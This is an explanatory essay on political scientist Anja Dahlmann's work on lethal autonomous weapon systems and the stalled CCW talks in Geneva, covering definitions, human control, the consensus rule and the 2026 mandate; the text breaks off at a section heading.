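# Anja Dahlmann on the Geneva talks about lethal autonomous weapons

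## Who Anja Dahlmann is and what the Geneva talks are about

Anja Dahlmann is a German political scientist who studies how states negotiate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, and Dahlmann has followed the talks as a researcher and adviser. The talks have not yet led to a treaty. Marxsen wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (17 November 2026) that states had failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree a convention on artificial intelligence in weapon systems.

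Dahlmann completed a master's degree in political science, with some international and European law, at Göttingen in 2013. She then worked at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin think tank, where she led a research group called the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). In October 2021 she became head of the Berlin office of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Her doctoral thesis, begun in January 2020, uses the Geneva debate as a case study of how international norms develop. IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists her post as paused since 11 March 2025.

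The German Foreign Office, which leads the German delegation in Geneva, paid for iPRAW and funds the IFSH project she belongs to. These ties are relevant when her proposals are close to Germany's, although in 2019 she and a co-author also urged the government to define what it means by human control. In 2017 she told an audience that she did not belong to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations behind the call for a ban.

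Her views shift a little from text to text, and some of the texts have co-authors, so it helps to keep them apart:

- In December 2017 Dahlmann spoke alone at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. The CCC, the association behind it, listed the talk as *Regulating Autonomous Weapons*.
- Between September 2018 and March 2019 she wrote a commentary, the European Leadership Network's *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The network's author page for her, *Anja Dahlmann*, has it under another title, *Towards a Regulation of Autonomous Weapons – A Task for the EU?*
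- In March 2019 came a long research paper with Marcel Dickow, then her head of division at SWP: Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.
- In April 2021 she published a shorter German paper on human control with two colleagues: Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*.

In 2022 she published a sole-authored chapter on drones and LAWS. Judging by their titles, her 2024 publications cover a wider range of topics. She wrote a handbook chapter with Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan on the "digital battlefield", a chapter with ten colleagues on containing arms build-ups for Germany's yearly peace report, and a policy brief with Sina Brauer arguing that arms control must be consistently feminist.

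### The treaty and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) aims to restrict or ban weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty whose specific rules are in separate protocols on weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body, landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The convention has 128 member states, according to Fersen (2026) in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*.

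Most of these protocols only limit how armies may use a weapon. Dahlmann and Dickow count only one preventive ban in the CCW's history, the one on blinding lasers. It is the obvious precedent for a preventive ban on LAWS, but not a very encouraging one, because the key states thought blinding lasers too cruel and saw no military need for them. Nobody could say the same of autonomous weapons, in which several large powers are investing.

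The subject reached the United Nations in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed LAWS in a report to the Human Rights Council. The CCW took it up in 2014 and held three informal meetings of experts to show diplomats what the technology could do. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work. All CCW states belong to the group, and any one of them can block a decision by objecting.

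### Defining a weapon by its functions

Dahlmann defines LAWS by two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Arms control usually begins by naming an object, such as a cluster bomb, but Dahlmann and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for LAWS. Autonomous functions can sit in an aircraft, a ship or a ground vehicle, or be spread across a network in which one machine finds the target and another fires. Defining LAWS by technology doesn't work either, because the technology will change and a label like "artificial intelligence" is vague.

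This is close to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wording that the 2021 paper recommends as a possible solution. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still uses nearly the same wording and adds that such weapons are already in use.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person chooses the target and decides to fire. When a listener in 2017 brought up the protests at Ramstein, the American air base in Germany, Dahlmann replied that drone warfare was a different topic, with plenty of problems of its own. She and Dickow treat such drones only as precursors to autonomous weapons. But they point out that a software update could easily make an existing system more autonomous, so a drone outside the definition might later fall within it.

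The harder case is Phalanx, an American gun system that has defended ships against incoming objects since the 1970s and can do so without a human picking each target. Dahlmann said in 2017 that it might or might not count as LAWS. The 2019 paper distinguishes air defence systems from LAWS by adding the condition that LAWS could operate in complex and changing surroundings, whereas air defence systems work in simple, clearly structured ones. By 2021 she and her co-authors had dropped that condition. They accept that MANTIS, a German air defence system, meets the definition, but argue that in many settings it is under sufficient human control even when it fires without human intervention, because people have decided beforehand what it may shoot at and where.

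The 2021 answer seems the best of the three. It allows a broad definition because what is forbidden no longer depends on the definition but on human control. By this Dahlmann means that a person understands the situation and can intervene. The answer also spares states an awkward choice, since most, including Germany, refuse any wording that would outlaw weapons they already own.

Phillips, in a volume on the website of Austria's defence ministry, complains that the American and ICRC definitions are undifferentiated, and the complaint would also apply to Dahlmann's broad definition. A landmine shows the difficulty because it kills whoever steps on it with no further human intervention. In 2017 one of her listeners proposed simply adding LAWS to the existing ban on anti-personnel mines. She answered that it depends on what one means by autonomy, that weapons acting in dynamic spaces with machine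 learning are far more complex and bring different problems, and that the mine ban would not be enough. Her answer is reasonable as policy, but she declined to define autonomy, so her definition of LAWS does not by itself exclude landmines.

"Don't use a Terminator picture, please", Dahlmann told anyone in the hall who might write about the subject. The image suggests that trouble starts when machines have human-like minds and intentions of their own, and a politician who waits for that would miss the earlier problems. Current systems, she said, are statistics with a competence for particular tasks, and trouble starts well before machines have minds, as more autonomous functions are added along the targeting cycle. In the American version of that cycle, forces find a possible target, fix its identity and position, track it, choose a weapon and get legal approval, engage, and assess the result.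 Software that filters sensor data at the early steps already shapes what the person at the later steps sees. Dahlmann and Dickow describe a creeping development in which more sensors produce more data than people can handle, so filters take over more of the choosing and the operator ends up as a supervisor.

### The reasons for regulation and the replies to them

Dahlmann acknowledges that autonomous weapons have military advantages. They can react faster than people and sometimes strike more precisely. They don't need a constant communication link, so they could operate under water or in bunkers. Her objections concern law, responsibility, dignity and security.

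International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to break off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. In 2017 Dahlmann was "pretty sure" that applying such abstract principles in a changing situation always needs human judgement, and she invited the audience to correct her. The 2019 paper is more definite and contains two separate arguments. The first is that nobody had managed to translate the principles into rules for machines. The second is that even if someone did, the human would remain the subject of the law and would therefore have to make the decision.

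Military planners, most openly in the United States, hope instead that algorithms will distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do. Dahlmann and Dickow concede that this may work in simple surroundings without people. They object that planners generalise from such cases, and that a change in the environment or in the enemy's tactics can make such generalisations fail.

The argument about machine rules is based on the software of 2019, and better software could weaken it. It still seems to hold for weapons now in the field, if GIGA (2026), a German research institute, is right that the systems used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan are unreliable at telling civilians from fighters in built-up areas. The argument about the legal subject does not depend on accuracy, but it does not justify a full ban. A commander who sets the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance has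 also made a human decision, and even according to the 2019 paper, some of the weighing can take place before an attack. The dispute is therefore about how much can be decided beforehand and how long those decisions remain valid. In her own commentary, Dahlmann accordingly argues only that the need for a human decision-maker limits autonomous targeting considerably, without necessarily forbidding it. The research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) reached a similar conclusion in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), finding that such weapons do not violate international law in principle but pose central challenges to international humanitarian law.

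The first question after the 2017 talk was whether auditable algorithms could commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Dahlmann replied that a machine will not rape because it wants to, but someone can program it to, so the problem only shifts to whoever programs it. She added that machines do not get angry but also have no compassion, and will not stop in front of a person whom a soldier might have spared. Her point about programming is a good one about cruelty, but she did not address auditing or the probably stronger argument that machines might make fewer mistakes.

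Dahlmann is also concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. A machine cannot be held responsible in court, product liability may not cover every error, and a commander may fail to understand a complex system even after long testing and training. In the commentary, she names strict liability as a partial solution. Under strict liability, whoever uses a dangerous object pays for the damage even if they were not at fault. That could compensate victims, but it would not establish who was guilty of a crime.

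Other experts see less of a gap, because command responsibility under IHL already makes commanders answer for the lawfulness of any attack they order, whatever weapon carries it out. Dahlmann and colleagues respond that it only makes sense to attribute the effects to commanders who could foresee them. One could object that using a weapon one cannot predict is itself the fault. Even so, a court would need some standard of how predictable a weapon has to be, which is an argument for writing one down. Governments have remained concerned, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among those raising the accountability gap.

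Her texts differ most in tone on human dignity. In the talk she called ethics "maybe" the most important dimension, and said one can argue that people in war have at least a right to die by another human's decision. In their paper, she and Dickow argue more firmly that a robot does not understand what it means to kill, so the person it selects becomes a data point, a mere object. They write that this violates the dignity of soldiers as much as of civilians, and that no technical progress can repair it. The 2021 paper adds that someone should have to carry a military strike on their conscience.

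A utilitarian looks only at results, and would accept a violation of dignity if autonomous weapons saved many lives. Dahlmann's commentary reports both this position and the deontological one, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, without choosing between them. The 2021 paper relies on German law instead. German courts tend towards the deontological view, so if one follows them and also accepts that too much automation in choosing targets violates dignity, autonomous weapons are probably not an option for the German armed forces. This argument may bind Germany, but governments with other legal traditions also vote in Geneva, and it gives them little reason to agree.

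Her last reason is security. Of the security risks, escalation within a conflict worried her most in 2017. When both sides use autonomous weapons, nobody can predict well how the systems will react to each other, and they may act too fast for people to follow. She compared this problem to high-frequency trading on stock markets, where people already struggle to understand what the programs are doing. She also feared an arms race and the spread of weapons whose software is easy to copy and whose parts are mostly available on the civilian market.

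The 2021 paper argues that human control serves the military too, because no general wants a weapon that starts a war by accident. This gives armed forces a reason to keep control, but competition can override it. According to the 2019 paper, once one side fields systems that react faster than humans, the others will feel they must have them as well, whatever they would have preferred. To hold back, each side then needs some assurance that its opponent is doing the same.

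It is doubtful that the CCW can provide it. When asked in 2017 about private individuals and armed groups getting hold of such weapons, Dahlmann said that the CCW's focus on IHL was important but "not broad enough", and that proliferation was discussed only marginally. She and Dickow saw an indirect remedy in a rule requiring human control during targeting, which would slow the weapons down and so reduce the risk of escalation without mentioning it. Kmentt, an Austrian ambassador, made a similar complaint about the forum nearly nine years after her talk. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium* (2026), he said that its strong focus on IHL still kept peace and security, proliferation and human rights out of the discussion.

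## The consensus rule and why the talks stalled

Dahlmann attributes the slow progress mainly to the CCW's consensus rule, whereas Kmentt criticizes what the CCW discusses. Under the rule, the chair proposes a text, and it passes if no state objects. This is less demanding than unanimity because a delegation can dislike a decision without objecting to it.

### Where one objection is enough

A state can object before discussion begins. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 Review Conference. These conferences review the convention every five years. This one never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN's text of the final document. The states also did not carry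 out the formal review. They still made a decision about LAWS, so blocking the agenda delays the other states and probably weakens their bargaining position, but does not end the meeting.

The expert group needs consensus even to choose a chair. UN (2022) papers describe a written "silence procedure", in which a nomination goes through unless a state objects before a deadline. The group also needs consensus to adopt its report, and without a report the states have no agreed findings to build on. In her slides, *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS*, Dahlmann (2024) marks one point on her timeline of the talks with the words "no consensus for a report, almost no mandate for following years".

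The mandate is the most sensitive of these decisions because it expires. A state that wants to end the talks can do so alone by refusing to renew it. So far the reluctant states have always let the talks on LAWS continue, perhaps because they prefer a forum where they have a veto to one where they don't.

A new protocol would also need consensus, but it would bind only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 members in May 2026, out of 128 CCW states. A government that dislikes a protocol can therefore stay out without using its veto. The veto lets it go further and stop other states from setting a standard within the CCW, which could embarrass it even if it never signed. Dahlmann and Dickow similarly write that even a treaty outside the UN could have a normative effect, though no legal effect on states that are not party to it.

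### The forecast of 2019

In March 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow used this rule to forecast the outcome of the talks. They counted 28 states in favour of a legally binding ban, including many developing and emerging countries, and named the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea as opponents. They thought states were divided by whether they could develop LAWS and had shown an interest in doing so. Because any one opponent could block a ban, they considered a protocol unlikely and thought the rule would most likely lead to a compromise.

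The claim about capability fits the main opponents better than it fits other states. France and Germany took a middle position in Geneva, although they are developing a combat aircraft system with Spain and had not agreed by 2021 how much autonomy it should have. The United Kingdom opposed any regulation. The list of opponents has also changed. When a General Assembly committee called for negotiations in October 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against, joined by North Korea and Belarus but not by South Korea. This does little to weaken the argument, because under the consensus rule one determined opponent can block an agreement.

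The step from a veto to a compromise is weaker, because a veto can just as easily produce nothing. Opponents will compromise only if they prefer a weak text to no text, and Dahlmann and Dickow had evidence that the most important opponent did not. The two had a political declaration in mind as the compromise, but they note in a footnote that by the end of 2018 the United States had spoken out against any political declaration in the CCW.

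### Why Dahlmann backed a political declaration

France and Germany had proposed the declaration in a joint working paper in 2017. It would commit states politically but not legally. Dahlmann and Dickow write that it could set out principles such as human control, with more detail on how states should put them into practice. By early March 2019 there was still no draft.

In her European Leadership Network commentary, Dahlmann called a politically binding acknowledgement that humans must keep control "a feasible first step". She argued that the states needed some sort of outcome after years of very slow progress, and that a legally binding text was unlikely to win consensus. She also wanted the EU to speak with one voice and thought the Franco-German proposal could be a starting point. At the time, the EU had no common position beyond noting that international humanitarian law applies, which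 is unsurprising for a group that included both Austria, which called for a ban, and the United Kingdom.

She warned in the 2019 paper that the declaration she proposed might stop further negotiations. Governments that have signed a declaration can say that the matter is settled. The two sponsors, Germany and France, already disagreed about what should follow it. Germany described the declaration as a step towards a binding ban, while France had not shown itself open to legally binding instruments.

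As a remedy, Dahlmann's commentary proposed writing a call for further talks and reviews into the declaration. This is a sensible but weak precaution, because each later mandate would again need consensus. The clause could secure more meetings but not a treaty. The 2019 paper seems to reflect this limit, since it says that further political pressure would have to follow.

In 2018 the United States refused even a declaration, but it has since moved towards the outcome Dahlmann warned of, a non-binding text that leads to nothing further. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomous functions can reduce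 the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly.

### Agreement on a phrase

By April 2021, Dahlmann and colleagues had found a fairly broad consensus that humans must keep a decisive role when armed forces kill, but no clarity about what this requires in practice. They call this lack of clarity "one reason" for the stalled talks. In the same paper, they also keep Dahlmann's earlier explanation, describing a protocol as rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

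The positions they collected show how much a shared phrase can hide:

- Germany wanted the operator to know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and the way the two interact, but did not insist on constant physical control.
- The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping made up mostly of developing countries, wanted a legal duty of human control together with a ban on LAWS.
- Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to work out the details for itself, and saw no use in universal standards.
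- China also accepted the principle. Dahlmann and her co-authors doubted that it would hold to it, given its military plans for artificial intelligence.
- The United States rejected the phrase and spoke of "appropriate human judgment". Its concern was that a weapon carries out what the commander intends, and it argued that automation can help with that while direct manual control can get in the way.

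According to the paper, the slow pace of the international talks also leads governments to hold back on national rules while they wait for Geneva. They then come to the talks without worked-out rules of their own, which probably makes agreement even harder to reach.

Still, confusion may not have been the obstacle in every case. Russia was clear that it wanted the concept of human control to stay undefined at the international level. Better research on human control may help a government that doesn't know what to ask for, but it won't persuade one that prefers to decide for itself.

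### From the 2021 forecast to the 2026 mandate

Dahlmann sounded more hopeful on 1 December 2021, the day before the talks resumed. In the IFSH press release *Internationale Beratungen über autonome Waffen gehen in die nächste Runde* (2021), she saw "the chance for a stronger mandate" after a long delay, which would allow states to enter real negotiations on a legally binding protocol the following year. The Review Conference later that month gave the expert group two five-day sessions in 2022. Negotiations on a protocol did not begin that year and have not begun since. This doesn't refute her, since she spoke only of a chance, but the more sceptical paper of April 2021 was closer to what happened.

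The mandates did move forward in small steps. For the first meeting in 2014, states had asked only for an informal discussion of questions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they told the expert group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework". In November 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so the work could continue without any state giving way on whether the result would be legally binding.

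The 2023 mandate was the first to run for three years. The group had to report by the 2026 Review Conference but finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group needed almost all of the time. Its Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The statement also went to the yearly meeting of CCW states that November. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, timed that meeting at 31 minutes. The meeting's president had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate.

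By September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the elements. The expert group met from 31 August and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The report contained agreed elements on what counts as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and how people should keep them within the law.

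What remained was to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the most ambitious plan, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All of these except Panama had earlier joined Germany in a paper on human control, but Germany was not among the sponsors this time. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The decision that states reached in the early hours of 21 November took something from both sides:

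| Proposal or decision | What the experts produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Under the official wording, the group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞 reports from the final document that the instrument should set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and ways to carry them out. The group must also consider whether the law needs further codification and development. In its 2028 report, it will make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

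The word "negotiate" is missing from the final document. Løvold writes that Russia refused to accept it. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said only that some countries had objected and that the states settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames the United States. The final document does not record who objected or why, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have blocked a negotiating mandate by itself or was content to let Russia do it.

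### Which explanation fits better

The autumn of 2026 is a fairly good test of Dahlmann's two explanations. If unclear content had been the main obstacle, an agreed text should have allowed negotiations to begin. The states had such a text on 4 September, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate on it. The United States said in its paper that a treaty was the wrong kind of document, not that the elements were too vague for one. This favours the explanation from 2019, opposition combined with a veto.

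The explanation from 2021 still partly holds, because the experts had reached agreement partly by leaving things out. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC complained that they had failed to agree on prohibitions and restrictions and had merely confirmed general principles of IHL. It added that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not make it into the final text. States therefore still disagree about content, but when a widely supported rule is left out of a consensus text, a veto is at least as likely a cause as confusion.

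Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure is not quite comparable with the 28 states that wanted a ban in 2019, because a binding instrument could also permit some LAWS under conditions. It also counts states in general rather than CCW members specifically, so it shouldn't be read as 98 out of 128. Even so, support for binding rules has clearly grown a great deal while the mandate has changed much less, as one would expect under a rule that gives 98 supporters no more power than 28.

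The talks have moved from discussing questions to drafting an instrument, so "stalled" is perhaps too strong a word. They have stalled on whether the instrument should be legally binding, which states left open in 2023 and again in 2026. Before a protocol can be adopted, the experts must agree on a text and then on a recommendation that it be binding, and the states must then accept it. Russia or any other state can object at each of these steps.

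### The case for consensus

The best defence of the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. Japan made this case to the UN in 2024, arguing that in a severe security environment, rules can be effective only if states make them by consensus and all the relevant states take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 explains that if the United States, Russia, China and North Korea stay outside a protocol, it will bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

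Dahlmann's own analysis partly supports this defence. If armed forces adopt faster weapons because they expect their rivals to do so, a treaty without those rivals gives them little reason to stop. The September report also counts in favour of consensus, because Russia and the United States let it pass and will find it harder to dismiss than a text that others had adopted against their votes.

Critics reply that states can take part in the talks without accepting any limits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, said after the conference that consensus had produced "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The Japanese argument also has a legal answer. If the CCW could adopt a protocol by majority, Russia and the United States could stay out and remain as free as they are now, and the other states would at least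 have a rule among themselves. Defenders of consensus can answer that the big powers might then walk out and end any chance of a later agreement.

Much therefore depends on whether waiting is likely to change the big powers' position, and on what harm it does. In twelve years of talks they have accepted general principles but no new legal limit on their weapons. Dahlmann and Dickow already complained in 2019 that the states whose resistance threatened the talks were also the ones pushing the technology forward. Delay favours those states, because they can go on building the weapons while the experts meet for ten days a year.

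## From the 2019 guiding principles to prohibitions and regulations

Although they could not agree on a treaty, the CCW states did agree on some content. In November 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles on LAWS, which are not binding and which they affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, reproduce the official wording. Grouped by subject, with the official letters, the principles are as follows:

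- Law: IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS (a). In line with their existing obligations, states that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances (e). They should consider using the new technologies to uphold IHL (h).
- Human responsibility: Humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle (b). Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. It can take various forms at various stages, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities (c). States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through a responsible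 chain of human command and control (d).
- Risk: States should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the danger that terrorist groups acquire the weapons or that they spread (f). Risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment (g).
- Policy: Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human (i). The CCW's work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations (k).

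Ten of the eleven guiding principles date from August 2018 and appear as "possible guiding principles" in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). A year later, the group dropped the word "possible", kept the wording of all ten and added principle (c).

The addition was a limited step towards human control. In 2018 the experts had noted that human responsibility could extend, where feasible, to intervening in a weapon's operation if IHL required it, but none of the eleven principles mentions intervention. In 2019 the United States also insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. "Human-machine interaction" became the general term.

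In March 2019, when only the ten possible principles existed, Dahlmann and Dickow called them "a first cautious and non-binding attempt towards an agreement" and thought that a political declaration could still follow. By April 2021, Dahlmann and colleagues described the eleven guiding principles as one building block of a larger framework, which they saw as a preliminary stage of a binding protocol.

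The British organisation Article 36 was harsher in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). It argued that (a) settles nothing, because no state had ever denied that IHL applies to LAWS, and that (e) repeats a duty already in treaty law. It traced (h) mainly to the United States and objected that commanders can already comply with the law in every case, if necessary by not attacking. It found (c) useful, but "only as a placeholder".

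"Building block" still seems a fair, if slightly generous, description of the guiding principles. A state that put an autonomous gun on its land border could claim to follow all eleven by pointing to a legal review, a chain of command, a risk assessment and some form of human-machine interaction. The principles don't indicate how much interaction would be enough.

France and Germany nevertheless presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of states. Article 36 remarked that this allowed the two countries to say they had kept their promise while the content stayed the same. The alliance did call for work on the principles' "further elaboration and expansion", which is close to the clause on further talks that Dahlmann had wanted in such a declaration.

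### What human control requires

The 2021 paper goes further than principle (c). Dahlmann and her co-authors start from the ICRC's view that the last human decision must be fairly close in time and space to the weapon's effect, and that users must be able to predict what the weapon will do. iPRAW, the research group in which all three worked, derived two minimum requirements from this: at least one person must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Developers must make both possible when they build the weapon ("control by design"), and soldiers must be able to do both when they use it ("control in use").

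Each requirement is of little use without the other, because an operator needs a good picture of the scene to know when to stop the weapon and a link to the weapon to stop it.

Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to make a related point about the quality of human involvement. If software filters the information and a person merely releases the attack at the end, that person has not really taken part in the decision. Critics reply that this standard is too demanding, since commanders already receive a lot of filtered information. Dahlmann and colleagues agree that commanders do, but they don't think this makes the standard too demanding. They don't want to restrict technical help as long as human understanding keeps enough weight. They worry that several assistance systems, each harmless alone, can together cause a gradual loss of control.

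They also hold that no single definition fits every use. How much control is appropriate depends on three factors that affect one another: the parameters of the attack, such as the type of target and the time frame, the target's surroundings, and the human-machine interaction. If an attack could harm civilians and the weapon operates for days over a large area, people have to interact with it fairly closely so that they can react to surprises and revise their legal judgements.

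The authors think looser supervision is probably enough for a system that shoots down missiles on the open sea, because it has a narrow type of target and there are usually few civilians nearby. Judged by the same factors, the system would need closer supervision in a busy strait under an air route.

The contrasting case is a system on land meant to keep combatants from crossing a border. Farmers and refugees may walk the same paths as soldiers, and a soldier may want to surrender. The system also stays in place for a long time, so a judgement made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Someone therefore has to watch closely enough to notice the change and have time to stop the weapon. The paper doesn't specify how closely, or whether a person must approve each shot.

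MANTIS, the German air defence system, is the hardest test of their definition. They accept its automatic mode in many settings, so the ability to intervene cannot mean that a person approves every shot. But when a projectile arrives within seconds, a supervisor can do little except switch the system off or limit it beforehand, which makes the second requirement rather weak. That seems acceptable for a gun that fires at incoming projectiles, but the same reasoning applied to the border would permit the kind of weapon they want to constrain. Much therefore depends on what the weapon shoots at, perhaps more than their two-part definition suggests.

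In a statement to the expert group, iPRAW pointed out that limits on area and time may help a commander contain a weapon's problematic effects but do not make the weapon itself more predictable.

### Control and judgment

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". A Pentagon directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people using them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Australia also disliked "control", because states could interpret it in contradictory ways.

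Part of the dispute is about words. The Americans take "control" to mean direct manual intervention, which Dahlmann and her co-authors do not require. But the two sides also differ on what people must do once a weapon is active. In the border gun example, a commander who has studied the terrain, chosen the type of target and switched the gun on has exercised judgment, and might satisfy the American rule even if nobody watches afterwards. The 2021 definition still requires somebody to understand the situation and be able to intervene while the gun is active.

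According to Dahlmann and colleagues, the United States focuses more on checking the effects of strikes, while Germany wants to regulate the decision process more closely. They illustrate the American approach with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the data of all the armed services. Software would build a real-time picture of the battlefield, warn of threats and suggest responses. Human decisions would play a much smaller role than they do today, even though nobody is pursuing automation for its own sake.

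### Three ways to arrange the rules

Dahlmann's texts contain three arrangements of possible rules that are easy to confuse, because human control is important in all of them.

In 2021, Dahlmann proposed a general duty of human control. In the April paper, she and her co-authors suggested putting the duty into a CCW regulation and leaving the details to collections of best practices and other non-binding documents. That December, in the IFSH press release, she said a protocol should contain the duty "and thereby ban weapons and uses" that lack such control. The ban would follow from the duty, so states wouldn't need a list of forbidden weapons. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* likewise describes the aim of new law as a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control rather than a prohibition on a category of weapons.

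The legality of using the border gun would depend only on whether someone understands the situation well enough and can intervene. The same gun could be legal with an attentive crew and illegal without one. If its design made control impossible, every use would be illegal.

The April paper uses "LAWS" in two senses. Where it says the duty would amount to a ban on LAWS, it means weapons without sufficient human control. Under its broader definition, which also covers MANTIS, the duty would leave some LAWS legal.

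Under the two-tier approach, states prohibit some weapons and regulate others. In July 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted a working paper to the expert group proposing such an approach. In a written statement for a Bundestag subcommittee in May 2023, Dahlmann summarised it as a proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate autonomy below that threshold to secure human control. She counted it among several promising proposals that showed clear convergence but lacked consensus. She did not call it "two-tier", and the term does not appear in the 2021 paper or her 2024 slides.

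The idea predates 2022. Dahlmann and Dickow mention that Germany's 2013 coalition agreement combined a ban on fully automated weapons with international rules for unmanned systems below that threshold. Article 36's *Towards regulation from contributions to the CCW* (2020) likewise separated the question of which systems are fundamentally unacceptable from that of how to keep meaningful human control over the rest.

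Under this approach, the first question about the border gun is whether it is fully autonomous. If it is, states must not have it, however carefully they would use it. Otherwise, they may use it under conditions such as limits on area and duration. A government would therefore have an incentive to add an off switch and declare the gun less than fully autonomous. Applying the rules for less autonomous weapons would then mean establishing whether anyone is in a position to use the switch sensibly, which the duty of human control requires from the start.

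In her slides of April 2024, Dahlmann outlines a framework, headed "One Option", that combines "hard law" for general rules with "soft law" for specifications. The elements she lists are guiding principles, requirements for design, development and use, transparency or verification, and reviews with an advisory board. She refers the audience to iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), which divides the subject into the challenges a regulation should address, the human element at its core, and the elements of the framework.

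If the binding rule were the duty of human control, as in her 2021 paper, the law would require the owner of the border gun to keep it under human control. The non-binding part could contain advice on how many guns one operator can supervise, or how often someone must reassess the area. Experts could then update the advice without another ratification. A state that ignored it would not automatically break the law, and could argue that its own arrangements met the duty.

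The slides are therefore compatible with the 2021 proposal and look much like a continuation of it. They would also be compatible with a two-tier approach, since states could put both the prohibitions and the main regulations into the binding part.

### How far the 2026 text goes

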